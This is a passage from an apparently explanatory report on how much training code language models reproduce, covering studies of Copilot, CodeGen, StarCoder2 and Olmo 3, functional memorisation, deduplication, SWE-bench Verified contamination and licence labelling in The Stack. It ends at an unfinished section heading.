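A model that only predicts geometry should do about equally well on both versions of every scan. If it does much better on the original version of a famous scan but shows no such difference on the new scans, it has memorised the published text. The new scans are necessary because the original orientation may be easier to predict for another reason, such as a flat base whose points all have the same height. Researchers should also test the opening lines separately, since the results for data tables suggest that a model may have memorised only those.

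The experiment could miss a model that has memorised the shape but not the digits. To check, researchers could ask for each object by name and compare the results with the original, as Pu and colleagues did. A recognisable bunny would not be enough to show memorisation, because a model can calculate a rough one from general knowledge of what rabbits look like. The bunny would also have to match the details of the particular scan.

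As with other text, a match would not show which copy of the mesh the model had learned from. For a small model, researchers could delete one file from the training data and retrain. If the new model could no longer reproduce the mesh, the original model would have shown counterfactual memorisation of that file.

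## How much open-source code do models reproduce, and which files?

Published reproduction rates for source code range from less than 0.01 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Most of the difference comes from how researchers chose the code and what they counted.

### What Copilot's first users saw

Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, suggests code as a programmer types. During its early development, nearly 300 employees tried it in their daily work, and GitHub (2021) checked the Python suggestions it gave them for recited text. The check covered 453,780 suggestions over 396 user-weeks (calendar weeks in which one person used Copilot for Python). A program kept the suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Each punctuation mark counted as a word, and an average line of code has about ten words.

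This left 473 suggestions, which a GitHub engineer sorted by hand. Of these, 288 were near-duplicates of others on the list. Another 144 were repetitive text, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or the obvious way to do a common task. The remaining 41 were recitations. That is about one in 11,000 of all suggestions, or one every ten user-weeks, so someone who wrote Python every week would see about five a year.

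The 60-word minimum keeps this figure low. A one-line suggestion could qualify only if the match extended back into code the user had already written, so the filter would usually miss a short but distinctive line. GitHub was also studying its own product, although it published the matches so others could classify them differently.

### Tests on chosen code

Other researchers start from code that they know, or presume, was in the training data. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) took passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub. They kept 1,000 passages whose last 50 tokens CodeGen-2B-Mono could complete from the 100 tokens before. They then cut the prompt to 50 tokens and tested a range of models. The largest, CodeGen-16B-Mono, completed 47 per cent of these passages, all of which were already known to be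 extractable from a smaller model of the same family. That smaller model, CodeGen-2B-Mono, completed 30 per cent with the shorter prompt.

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2 on 1,000 Java passages from The Stack v2. They chose passages with more than three copies in the corpus, but did not check beforehand whether a model could complete them. Given 250 tokens, the 15-billion-parameter model completed the next 50 exactly in 54.9 per cent of cases. After fine-tuning on 20,000 other Java files, it completed 23.5 per cent. Fine-tuning may have made the text harder to extract without removing it from the weights.

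The fine-tuning files in the same experiment serve as a rough control. Before fine-tuning, StarCoder2 could already complete 30 per cent of their heavily copied passages when given 100 tokens, compared with 45.5 per cent of the passages from its training data. The fine-tuning files came from copyleft repositories, which StarCoder2's developers had excluded, and the dataset's creators had removed near-duplicates of files in The Stack, so the model must have learned the text from other files or been able to predict it. The two groups are not well matched, since licence text was probably more common among the fine-tuning passages, but the result suggests that the model could have completed much of the 45.5 per cent without training on the particular files tested.

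In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead sampled 20,000 outputs without a prompt, each up to 512 tokens long, from CodeParrot, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Python. They found 40,125 different runs of at least six lines that also occurred in the training data. As in the earlier searches of free output, the count rose with the amount of text. The first 5,000 outputs yielded 14,645 runs, and allowing outputs of up to 1,024 tokens raised the final total to 61,787. The study had no control group, so some of the matches may be ordinary code that any model would write.

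*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same model to measure what training on particular functions adds. For Olmo 3 32B, these were the versions before and after midtraining. The team sampled up to 5,000 functions of 10 to 50 lines from each dataset in the midtraining data, and used another language model to select those with meaningful logic, such as business rules. They gave each version the start of each function and up to 250 tokens of context, and counted a completion as near-verbatim if its BLEU score was at least 0.75.

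The later version reproduced 1.6 per cent of one set of Python functions, and the earlier version reproduced 1.2 per cent. The functions that only the later version reproduced made up 0.5 per cent of the set. Across all the models and programming languages, this share ranged from 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. It excludes functions the model had already memorised in pretraining, which matters because some of the functions were also in the pretraining data. It may also include a few functions that the later version could write because it had become better at programming.

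| Study | Model | What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | early Copilot | Python suggestions to employees | 0.009% |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | CodeGen-16B-Mono | passages that a smaller model had completed | 47% |
| Yang and colleagues | CodeParrot | outputs, counting any with six copied lines | about 57% |
| Salerno and colleagues | StarCoder2 15B | Java passages with more than three copies | 54.9% |
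| Salerno and colleagues | the same, after fine-tuning | the same passages | 23.5% |
| Meeus and colleagues | Olmo 3 and two others | functions with meaningful logic, reproduced only after added training | 0.3–1.0% |

The rates in this table come from different tests, so they don't rank the models. The passages behind the high rates are short and widely copied, and many are licences or lists of constants. Meeus and colleagues removed most such text and asked for a whole function, which is much harder to reproduce than 50 tokens. They also subtracted what the earlier version could do, while the other figures have no baseline subtracted. GitHub's figure is the closest to what a programmer would encounter, but it describes one product in 2021. None of the rates estimates how much of all public code a current commercial model could reproduce.

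### Licences, imports and lists of values

Yang and colleagues labelled 381 memorised snippets from outputs that CodeParrot wrote without a prompt, and another 381 from outputs that began with the opening of a function. A snippet could have more than one label. These were some of the most common:

| Content | No prompt | After the opening of a function |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or copyright notice | 216 | 222 |
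| Import statements, which load libraries | 129 | 112 |
| Configuration | 38 | 52 |
| Documentation inside functions | 30 | 50 |
| Calls to methods | 25 | 60 |
| Error handling | 9 | 32 |

Most files open with licences and imports. These remained common when the prompt was a function, because CodeParrot often finished the function and then started a new file. But function prompts drew out more than twice as many method calls and over three times as much error handling as tests without prompts. Tests without prompts therefore understate how much working code a programmer might receive.

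One example is a Python function named "read" that unpacks a message field by field. It matched code in an Apache-licensed repository word for word. The code resembles the output of Thrift, a tool that generates such functions, so near-identical versions probably exist in many other repositories. The 20,000 unprompted outputs also contained 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 secret keys from the training data.

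GitHub found a similar pattern in Copilot, where most recitations came near the beginning of a file, when there was little to show what the user wanted. In one case, Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, which had appeared more than 700,000 times in training. Another suggestion came almost entirely from coursework for a robotics class, which students had uploaded in several variations.

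Counts like these show which text is common in the output, but not which text is easiest to extract. For that, one needs the share of each type that a model completes. Salerno and colleagues labelled 899 of their Java passages and gave StarCoder2 15B a prompt of 100 tokens:

| Type of passage | Completed before fine-tuning | Completed after |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of values and similar data | 81% | 29% |
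| Licences | 76% | 12% |
| Program logic | 35% | 16% |
| Documentation | 30% | 9% |
| Tests | 8% | 8% |

Models therefore reproduce code that mainly stores data about as readily as licences. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found the same in Python, especially for small models. The smallest CodeGen-Mono model completed 38 per cent of the data passages but only 6 per cent of the program logic, while the largest completed 69 and 44 per cent. They suggest that models memorise dense lists of values because the lists offer little to generalise from. Another possible reason is that programmers tend to copy tables of constants unchanged but edit other code they borrow, so the training data would contain more exact copies of the tables.

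A 3D mesh consists almost entirely of stored values, which these results suggest could put it at high risk if it has been widely copied. Every passage in both experiments came from text with several copies, so the results are much less relevant to a scan that one person uploaded once than to a standard test model that hundreds of repositories include.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

None of the 41 recitations in GitHub's study came from code that appeared in fewer than ten files, and 35 came from code in more than a hundred. Yet text with many copies is often simple or standard text that a model could predict anyway. The fine-tuning experiment with StarCoder2 helps to separate the two effects, because Salerno and colleagues tested the same passages before and after the model trained on them. The results for the 15-billion-parameter model, with a 100-token prompt, were:

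| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Completed before | Completed after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The "before" column rises with the number of copies even though the model had not yet trained on these files. The increase from before to after is therefore a better measure of memorisation. It is 5 percentage points for one copy, 28 for two and 42 for three. It falls to 31 points in the last row, perhaps because the model could already complete so many of those passages. The model trained on the files three times, so even a passage with one copy appeared three times during training.

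In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of MATH to the pretraining data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. MATH is a public set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference to the models' scores, but the scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, about 2 per cent of the largest model's training data. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

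However, even one copy made the published solutions more probable than the team estimated any amount of training on clean data could. Reciting them was much harder. Even with 1,000 copies, switching from greedy decoding to ordinary random sampling cut the score by a factor of about 40.

Larger models generally memorise more. Among the CodeGen-Mono models, the share of passages completed rose from 10 per cent at 350 million parameters to 47 per cent at 16 billion. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that the largest model completed 93 per cent of the passages that the smallest could, along with many others, so larger models seem to memorise most of the text that smaller ones do. In the comparison by Meeus and colleagues, which subtracts what each model could already do, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was up to 50 per cent lower than for the 32-billion-parameter version.

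Salerno and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is an exception, with smaller models memorising more than larger ones. Their figures support this only for passages with more than three copies, where memorisation rose by 37 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter model and 31 in the 15-billion one. For passages with two copies, it rose by 17 points in the smaller model and 28 in the larger one.

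Like GPT-J, StarCoder2 15B reproduced more of the training passages when given a longer prompt, though the gains shrank. It reproduced 45.5 per cent of them after 100 tokens, 50.6 per cent after 150 and 54.9 per cent after 250.

### Corpus size and the order of training

Ten copies of a file make up a larger share of a small corpus than of a big one. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained a family of models to test whether this affects memorisation. The main models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English web text. The team inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, choosing at random how many times each would appear: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. Because the choice was random, the items left out are well-matched controls.

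The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, tested on little-known books. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen inserted passage a higher probability than a randomly chosen control, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Copies inserted | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 16 | 73% |
| 64 | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% |

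In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, the same number of copies had a stronger effect on nearly every kind of text. So a text's frequency relative to the corpus matters, as well as the number of copies. Sixteen copies in 500 billion tokens is one copy per 31 billion. A file would need about 157 copies to be as frequent in The Stack v3's training set of 4.9 trillion tokens. This is only a rough guide to the risk for code, because the team inserted prose and compared just two corpus sizes. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model also needed fewer copies than its 1-billion one, so leading models, which are much larger, may need fewer still.

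Memorisation also depends on when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained further 1-billion-parameter models in which the inserted texts appeared only during one part of training. The finished model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive text early in training.

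The CodeGen models fit this pattern. They trained first on The Pile, then on code in several languages and finally on Python alone. The largest model could complete 78 per cent of English passages from The Pile after the first stage, 35 per cent after the second and 22 per cent after the third. The final stage raised its score on Python passages from 30 to 47 per cent, though the model had also seen those files more often by then, which may partly explain the rise. Developers who save their best code for late in training, as the makers of Olmo 3 did with midtraining, probably make their models more likely to reproduce it.

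### Can a model memorise a file it saw once?

The results so far suggest that models rarely reproduce text verbatim if it appears only once in the training data. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) looked for exceptions in Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, whose developers published the training data in order and weights saved at many points during training. The team selected sequences that appeared once, early in training, and excluded repetitive text by keeping only sequences that a standard compression program could shrink by no more than a fifth. They then gave the model 32 tokens and measured the edit distance between its next 64 tokens and the original.

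The model memorised very few sequences. For those it did, the edit distance rose and fell as training continued but showed no overall trend, so the model did not gradually forget them. It failed to reproduce some sequences at one point but produced them almost intact thousands of training steps later, without encountering them again in between.

Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They added a little random noise to the model's weights 200 times and kept the version that came closest to the original text. This recovered many of the latent sequences, but not sequences that the model had never reproduced or had not yet trained on. Drawing 200 random outputs at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly tokens are chosen, did not recover the latent sequences. These sequences still had unusually high probabilities, so a test based on probability could find them.

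The model may have seen these texts more than once. The team counted another passage as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 tokens in a row, so they could have missed versions with small changes. Both printed examples look like text that would have such versions. One is an automated message from an Ubuntu chat channel telling Spanish speakers where to ask for help, and the other is a standard blog disclaimer. The model might memorise a unique source file after seeing it once, but these examples are weak evidence that it would.

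### How near-copies add up

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured the effect of such variations. They generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and hid ten versions of each in a different public-domain book. One version was the original, and the other nine had some tokens replaced. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books and calculated the chance that an original passage would score higher than a similar passage that they had left out:

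| What the book contained | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 59% |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens changed in nine of them | 68% |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens changed in nine of them | 87% |
| Ten exact copies | 90% |

Changing four tokens therefore made very little difference. Even with about a third of their tokens changed, the other versions still helped the model memorise the original. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) estimate in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. At that rate, an original and nine near-copies would have about the same effect as eight exact copies. They also found that the effect depends mainly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning.

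The number of exact copies is a poor measure of the risk that a model will reproduce public code, because near-copies are also linked to memorisation. Programmers create near-copies when they paste a function into their own project and rename a variable, or update the year in a licence header. Near-copies were common even in the general text of The Pile, where almost 30 per cent of duplicated sequences had at least one version with no more than four tokens changed. Meeus and colleagues found that Python functions that Olmo 3 reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in its midtraining data, compared with 0.2 for functions that it reproduced in neither text nor behaviour.

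### What deduplication leaves behind

According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deleting exact repeated passages from the training data cut verbatim memorisation by about a factor of ten. Carlini and colleagues examined the same models and confirmed that they memorised less overall. But deduplication helped only with sequences that had up to about 100 copies in the original corpus, perhaps because the most copied texts also have the most variants, and some of those survive.

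A common deduplication method deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere. Four changes spread evenly over 100 tokens leave no run that long, so the copy stays in. The MinHash method used for The Stack, which compares runs of five words, can also miss lightly edited copies. A 100-word passage contains 96 such runs. Four well-separated changes replace 20 of them, so the two versions share 76 of their combined 116 runs, a similarity of 0.66, just below the threshold of 0.7. Renaming a variable that appears in ten places may lower the similarity to about 0.3.

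MinHash also compares whole files, so the corpus keeps both of two programs that share only a licence header or one borrowed function. This may be why deduplication had so little effect on the Pythia models, whose developers trained one set on The Pile and another on a version without duplicate files. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took a set of English passages that another model had already been able to complete, and could extract 73 per cent of them from the largest ordinary model they tested and 72 per cent from its deduplicated counterpart. Another possible explanation is that the deduplicated models went through their smaller corpus one and a half times, which put back some of the repetition.

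File-level deduplication should therefore reduce memorisation most for libraries that people fork or bundle without changes. It has much less effect on functions that people paste into their own files, and almost none on licence headers.

### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it published in 2024. Each problem gives the model a bug report from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the old code, and the model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The project's own fix is the reference answer. It is public, so training data that includes a later version of the project may contain it.

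OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some problems were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, such as tests that rejected correct fixes. The second is that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not mention, but the model's written reasoning referred to a parameter of that name in a later release of Django, a popular web framework.

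OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every problem, over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference answers, so another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems.

The published examples differ in how strongly they indicate memorisation. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a Django login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and it produced the exact two-line fix. Much of that fix follows from the hint, but the fix also checks for a missing password, which the hint did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, almost word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so quoting them is evidence that the model had memorised an old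 version of the file, but not necessarily the fix. The strongest example is from Gemini 3 Flash, which was given only a problem's identification number and produced the description, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. The corrected pattern is in every later copy of Django, but the model must have learned which change the number refers to from the benchmark or from pages about it.

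The experiments on copying suggest that code from these projects is at high risk of being reproduced, since the projects are popular and exist in many slightly different releases. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it is unclear how many of the 500 problems the models could reproduce from memory. It now recommends another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found far fewer cases and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

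## Can a model reproduce a program's logic without copying its text?

Nearly all the reproduction rates so far depend on matching text, but two programs can do the same thing without sharing a line. A model could therefore reproduce the logic of a function it was trained on without text matching detecting it. Meeus and colleagues call this functional memorisation, and most of the evidence for it comes from their study.

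### Four types of code clone

Programmers copied and adapted each other's code long before language models existed, and software engineers call the resulting look-alikes clones. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, report that clones can make up 5 to 20 per cent of a software system, and describe four types. Take this Python function, which gives the price of posting a parcel:

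```
def postage(grams):
    if grams <= 100: return 1.20
    return 2.40
```

A type 1 clone differs only in its comments, spacing and layout:

```
def postage(grams):    # price in euros
    if grams <= 100:   return 1.20
    return 2.40
```

A type 2 clone can also have different names and fixed values:

```
def fee(weight):
    if weight <= 100: return 1.20
    return 2.60
```

A type 3 clone has added, missing or altered statements:

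```
def fee(weight):
    if weight <= 100: return 1.20
    return max(2.40, weight * 0.01)
```

A type 4 clone does the same job with different code. Here, the last line picks the second price if the parcel weighs more than 100 grams, and otherwise the first:

```
def cost(w):
    prices = [1.20, 2.40]
    return prices[w > 100]
```

A higher type number means less similar text, but not necessarily less similar behaviour. The type 4 example always gives the same price as the original, while the type 2 example charges more for heavy parcels. The type 2 rule is also too loose for data files, because it would count two OBJ files with the same face list as clones even if all their coordinates differed.

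*Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) points out that Yang and colleagues counted type 1 clones when they searched CodeParrot's output for copied lines. Such a search could miss a copy in which a single variable had been renamed.

*A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) calls types 3 and 4 "fuzzy", because researchers disagree about how similar the text or behaviour has to be. No general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, a limit that *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) traces to Rice's theorem. In practice, researchers run both programs on a sample of inputs, which can miss differences on other inputs.

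### Comparing models with and without the code

Even if a model's code behaves the same way as an existing program, that is not enough to show memorisation, since a good programmer may solve the same problem in the same way. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that ends in "range(10". The obvious next character is a closing bracket, whether or not the model has seen the file.

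They therefore test for counterfactual memorisation. An example counts as memorised if a model trained on it completes it with an edit distance of at most 10 per cent and a control model that was not trained on it fails to. Ideally, each example would have its own control model, trained on everything else. That would take far too much compute, so they use one control model trained on none of the examples.

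Pappu and colleagues applied this test to Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. Most of the code it memorised during fine-tuning stayed memorised after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage that trains a model to give answers people prefer.

Meeus and colleagues extend the idea from text to behaviour, again comparing versions of a model from before and after further training on the tested functions. A function is functionally memorised if it meets three conditions:

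1. The later version's code behaves like the training function on at least 80 per cent of the test inputs.
2. The later version's code is not a near-copy, meaning that its BLEU score is below 0.75.
3. The earlier version's code behaves like the training function on fewer than 80 per cent of the inputs.

The study used these pairs:

| Model | Earlier version | Later version | Functions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
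| Olmo 3, 32B and 7B | after pretraining | after midtraining | Python, Java, C, Rust, Go |
| StarCoder 15B | StarCoderBase | after about two passes through 35 billion tokens of Python | Python |
| CrystalCoder 7B | before the last phase of training | finished model | Python |

Each set contained 5,000 functions, except for Go (3,735) and Rust (2,612). A Llama model filtered for meaningful logic by selecting functions likely to reveal the inner workings of a real product or service. Only 7 to 10 per cent of functions passed this filter, so the results do not describe code in general.

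In most of the Olmo 3 tests, the earlier version was not a clean control, because the functions came from Stack-Edu, a collection that was also part of the pretraining data. This applies to the functions in Java, C, Rust and Go, and to one of the two Python sets. These tests therefore measure the effect of seeing the code again. The other Python set, CraneCode, is a heavily rewritten collection that overlaps less with the earlier training data.

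### How the agents tested behaviour

Most functions from real projects can't run alone, because they need libraries, databases or other parts of the program. The team gave each one to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs. They used Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7. The agent worked in four steps:

1. It read the training function and the file it came from, and designed ten varied inputs without looking at the two models' code.
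2. It built stand-ins for anything missing, such as a fake database that returned plausible records.
3. It ran the training function and both models' versions on every input.
4. It recorded everything observable, including returned values, errors, printed text, changed data and files written.

An input counted as a match only if all these records agreed. The team accepted a result if the training function ran on at least eight inputs that together exercised at least 80 per cent of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes. About 90 per cent of functions met this standard (80 per cent for Rust).

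The agent took two to five minutes per function on average, but simpler methods rarely worked. When the team had the same model write the inputs and supporting code without working as an agent, only 12.8 per cent of the CraneCode functions gave a usable result, even though the model had one chance to correct errors. Scores from different agents had correlations of between 0.74 and 0.79, so using another agent would probably change the verdict on some functions.

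### How often it happened

Between 0.3 and 3.4 per cent of the selected functions were functionally memorised:

| Model | Functions | Functionally memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | C and Rust | 3.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Java and Go | 1.7% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Python from CraneCode | 1.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | all five languages | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder 15B and CrystalCoder 7B | Python | 0.3–0.5% |

For Olmo 3 32B, these rates are overall at least as high as the study's rates for near-verbatim memorisation. StarCoder and CrystalCoder may have scored lower partly because they are worse at programming and wrote fewer working functions of any kind.

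The textual check missed 92.2 per cent of the functions that the behaviour test flagged for Olmo 3 32B. The model had not necessarily rewritten all of these from scratch. In one example, StarCoder reproduced code for turning a password into an encryption key, including the fixed text "salt_" and the 100,000 rounds of scrambling. Meeus and colleagues describe the differences from the original as marginal, yet the BLEU score was only 0.23. This looks more like a type 3 clone that BLEU missed than a type 4 clone.

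The behaviour test misses copies too. Olmo 3 wrote a function for fetching book ratings that was almost identical to the original, with a BLEU score of 0.88. But it replaced a secret key with the name of a variable, so the function failed on every input. In total, 66.9 per cent of the functions flagged by the textual check failed the behaviour test. Anyone auditing a code model would need both tests.

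### The commission table

The study's main example is a function that calculates a salesperson's commission from the city and the volume of sales. The rates are written into the code:

| Volume of sales | Sofia | Varna | Plovdiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 7% | 7.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Over 10,000 | 12% | 13% | 14.5% |

The prompt contained only the function's name and the names and types of its inputs and output, with no mention of Bulgaria or any rates. The earlier version of Olmo 3 32B invented flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. The later version named the three Bulgarian cities, used the same sales thresholds and, according to Meeus and colleagues, gave the exact rates.

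The training function stores each threshold with its rate and loops through the pairs, while the model's version stores only the rates and chooses between them with a series of "if" statements. The model's version also returns zero for an unknown city, where the original reports an error. The two functions agreed on 80 per cent of the inputs, and their BLEU score was 0.26.

The model could not have produced that table through programming skill alone, so it must have learned it from training data. The table is a public exercise for beginners rather than a company's secret. Its cities, thresholds and rates appear in SoftUni's *По-сложни проверки* ("More Complex Conditions"), a set of slides from a Bulgarian programming school. Many students have presumably published solutions, and the study shows three other versions of the function in Olmo 3's midtraining data. If the developers had deleted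 only the tested function, the model might well have learned the table anyway.

This also shows that the selection of sensitive functions was unreliable, since its instructions excluded coursework. Another example uses a hash function to search for a password's letters. It appears to be a solution to a puzzle from Advent of Code, an annual programming contest that the instructions also excluded.

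Copyright generally protects how a program is written, not what it does, so code that shares only another program's behaviour is much less likely to infringe than a copy of its text. Trade-secret law can protect the logic itself, but generally not after the owner has made it public. Meeus and colleagues argue that a leak of any of the selected functions would be a real intellectual-property violation, which goes too far even for functions that really come from a company's product.

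### A cheaper test

Because running every function is slow, the team asked a language model to read the two functions and judge whether they have the same logic. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68 per cent of the functions that the behaviour test had matched, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. BLEU found 29 per cent at the same rate.

Only 89 of the 4,510 CraneCode functions with usable results matched, so even a 1 per cent false-positive rate produces many false alarms. The judge would find about 61 of the matches and wrongly flag about 44 other functions, so roughly two in five of its flags would be wrong. That is accurate enough for choosing which functions to run, but not for accusing anyone of copying.

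The 68 per cent figure also applies only to CraneCode. For the other sets, the team used a Llama model as the judge. With the best of three prompts, it found between 26 per cent (in Rust) and 41 per cent (in Go) of the matches.

### Copies of the text and copies of the logic

Functions that Olmo 3 32B reproduced only in behaviour tended to have many semantic duplicates in the midtraining data, meaning functions with similar content but different text. The team found these by converting each function into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looking for close matches. The averages for Python were:

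| How the model reproduced the function | Textual near-duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| In behaviour only | 0.9 | 83.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 13.8 |

Functions with many textual duplicates often have many semantic duplicates too, so the team fitted a regression with both counts to separate their effects. For Python, an increase of one standard deviation in textual duplicates roughly doubled the odds of near-verbatim reproduction, while semantic duplicates had no clear effect. The same increase in semantic duplicates raised the odds of reproducing only a function's behaviour by about 19 per cent, and textual duplicates added little. The pattern was much the same in the other four languages.

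One plausible explanation is that a model learns a function's wording when it sees one version many times, and learns what the versions have in common when it sees many different ones. *SrDetection* (2026) gives an example of memory tied to wording, in which a model gave a leaked code sample an average probability of about 0.59 per token, but only 0.36 to 0.49 for ten rewritten versions with the same logic. This single example was chosen to show a detection method working, so it is not evidence of how common the pattern is.

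The duplicate counts do not prove that semantic duplicates cause functional memorisation, because simple, common tasks have many solutions online and are also easier for a model to solve without a memorised solution. Meeus and colleagues suggest removing semantic duplicates from training data, but did not test this by training a model.

Researchers tried to suppress 275 memorised Python functions by training Olmo 3 32B further. The most successful method taught the model to prefer functions with different logic, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This reduced memorisation and kept more than 90 per cent of the model's usefulness, a combined measure of its coding scores and the consistency of its other outputs. Other methods reduced memorisation to the earlier version's level, but usefulness fell by 20 to 25 per cent.

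### Did the model just become a better programmer?

Midtraining exposed Olmo 3 to the tested functions and also made it better at programming. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, rose from 37 to 51 per cent. Some functions may therefore count as memorised only because the later version could work out the answer.

Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the prompts did not describe what the function should do, so the model had little to work from. They add that the functions were selected for meaningful logic, so reproducing them matters even if the comparison is imperfect.

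The first reply is convincing for the commission table, but less so for a Go function the model wrote to limit how often a program accepts requests. The method is standard, and a better programmer could probably have worked it out from the function's context. The second reply may be a good reason to worry about confidential code, but it does not help distinguish memorisation from skill.

The results for C also suggest that chance plays a part. The later version of Olmo 3 32B matched the behaviour of 8.1 per cent of the functions and the earlier version matched 6.3 per cent, a net gain of about 1.8 percentage points. Yet 3.4 per cent count as functionally memorised, so the earlier version must have matched some functions that the later version did not, amounting to at least 1.6 per cent of the total. Extra training on those functions is unlikely to have caused these losses, so some of the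 gains probably also reflect random differences between the two versions.

A matched comparison would address both problems. Researchers could give the same two versions similar functions that neither had trained on, and measure how often only the later one reproduced them. Subtracting that rate would remove most of the effect of better programming and random variation. The functions would have to be new in both logic and text, which rules out fresh solutions to old exercises.

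No other group appears to have repeated the study or published a critique of it. An earlier version by Meeus and colleagues covered only Olmo 3 32B and Python, and the same team later added the results for other models and languages. The evidence that functional memorisation exists is good, because examples such as the commission table are hard to explain otherwise. The rates are much less certain, and the true figures may be well below 3.4 per cent even for the functions selected here.

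## What happens to a file's licence between the repository and the output?

Nearly every open-source licence requires anyone who passes the code on to keep its notices. When a model reproduces a licensed file, the model or the product around it has to supply the right notice. Often neither can, because the link between the code and its licence has already been lost.

### How a file gets its label

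Lozhkov and colleagues found no licence in GitHub's metadata for 96.93 per cent of the repositories in The Stack v2. Many of these repositories did have a licence, so the team ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on files with names such as LICENSE, MIT.txt or README.md. They applied each result to every file in the same folder and its subfolders, so a licence at the top of a repository covers everything inside.

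Version 3 works in much the same way. It keeps files with permissive licences and files for which the scan found no licence, and drops the rest. In both versions, the scan skips ordinary source files, even if they open with a licence notice.

Suppose a programmer publishes a file called parser.c under the GNU General Public License (GPL), with a notice at the top, and other people paste it into their own projects. In version 3, the label depends on what surrounds each copy:

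| Location of the copy | Licences the scan finds | Label | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | GPL | non-permissive | no |
| Project under the permissive MIT licence | MIT | permissive | yes |
| Same MIT project, in a folder with the GPL's text | MIT and GPL | non-permissive | no |
| Project without a licence file | none | no licence | yes |

The corpus loses the original file but keeps a copy labelled as permissive, even though the copy still contains the GPL notice. The pipeline makes the opposite error with the folder that contains the GPL's text, where it also drops any MIT-licensed files that the project's own developers put there. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* confirms that licence detectors make both errors, and describes near-identical code under different licences as an open research problem.

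*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the main licence of about half of the GitHub projects studied did not fully reflect the licences inside. It also maps copying between public repositories. Of 212 million pairs of projects that shared at least ten files, it rates 39 per cent as having a high risk of breaching a licence. In the largest high-risk group, with 35 million pairs, neither project had a licence.

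### What "no licence" means

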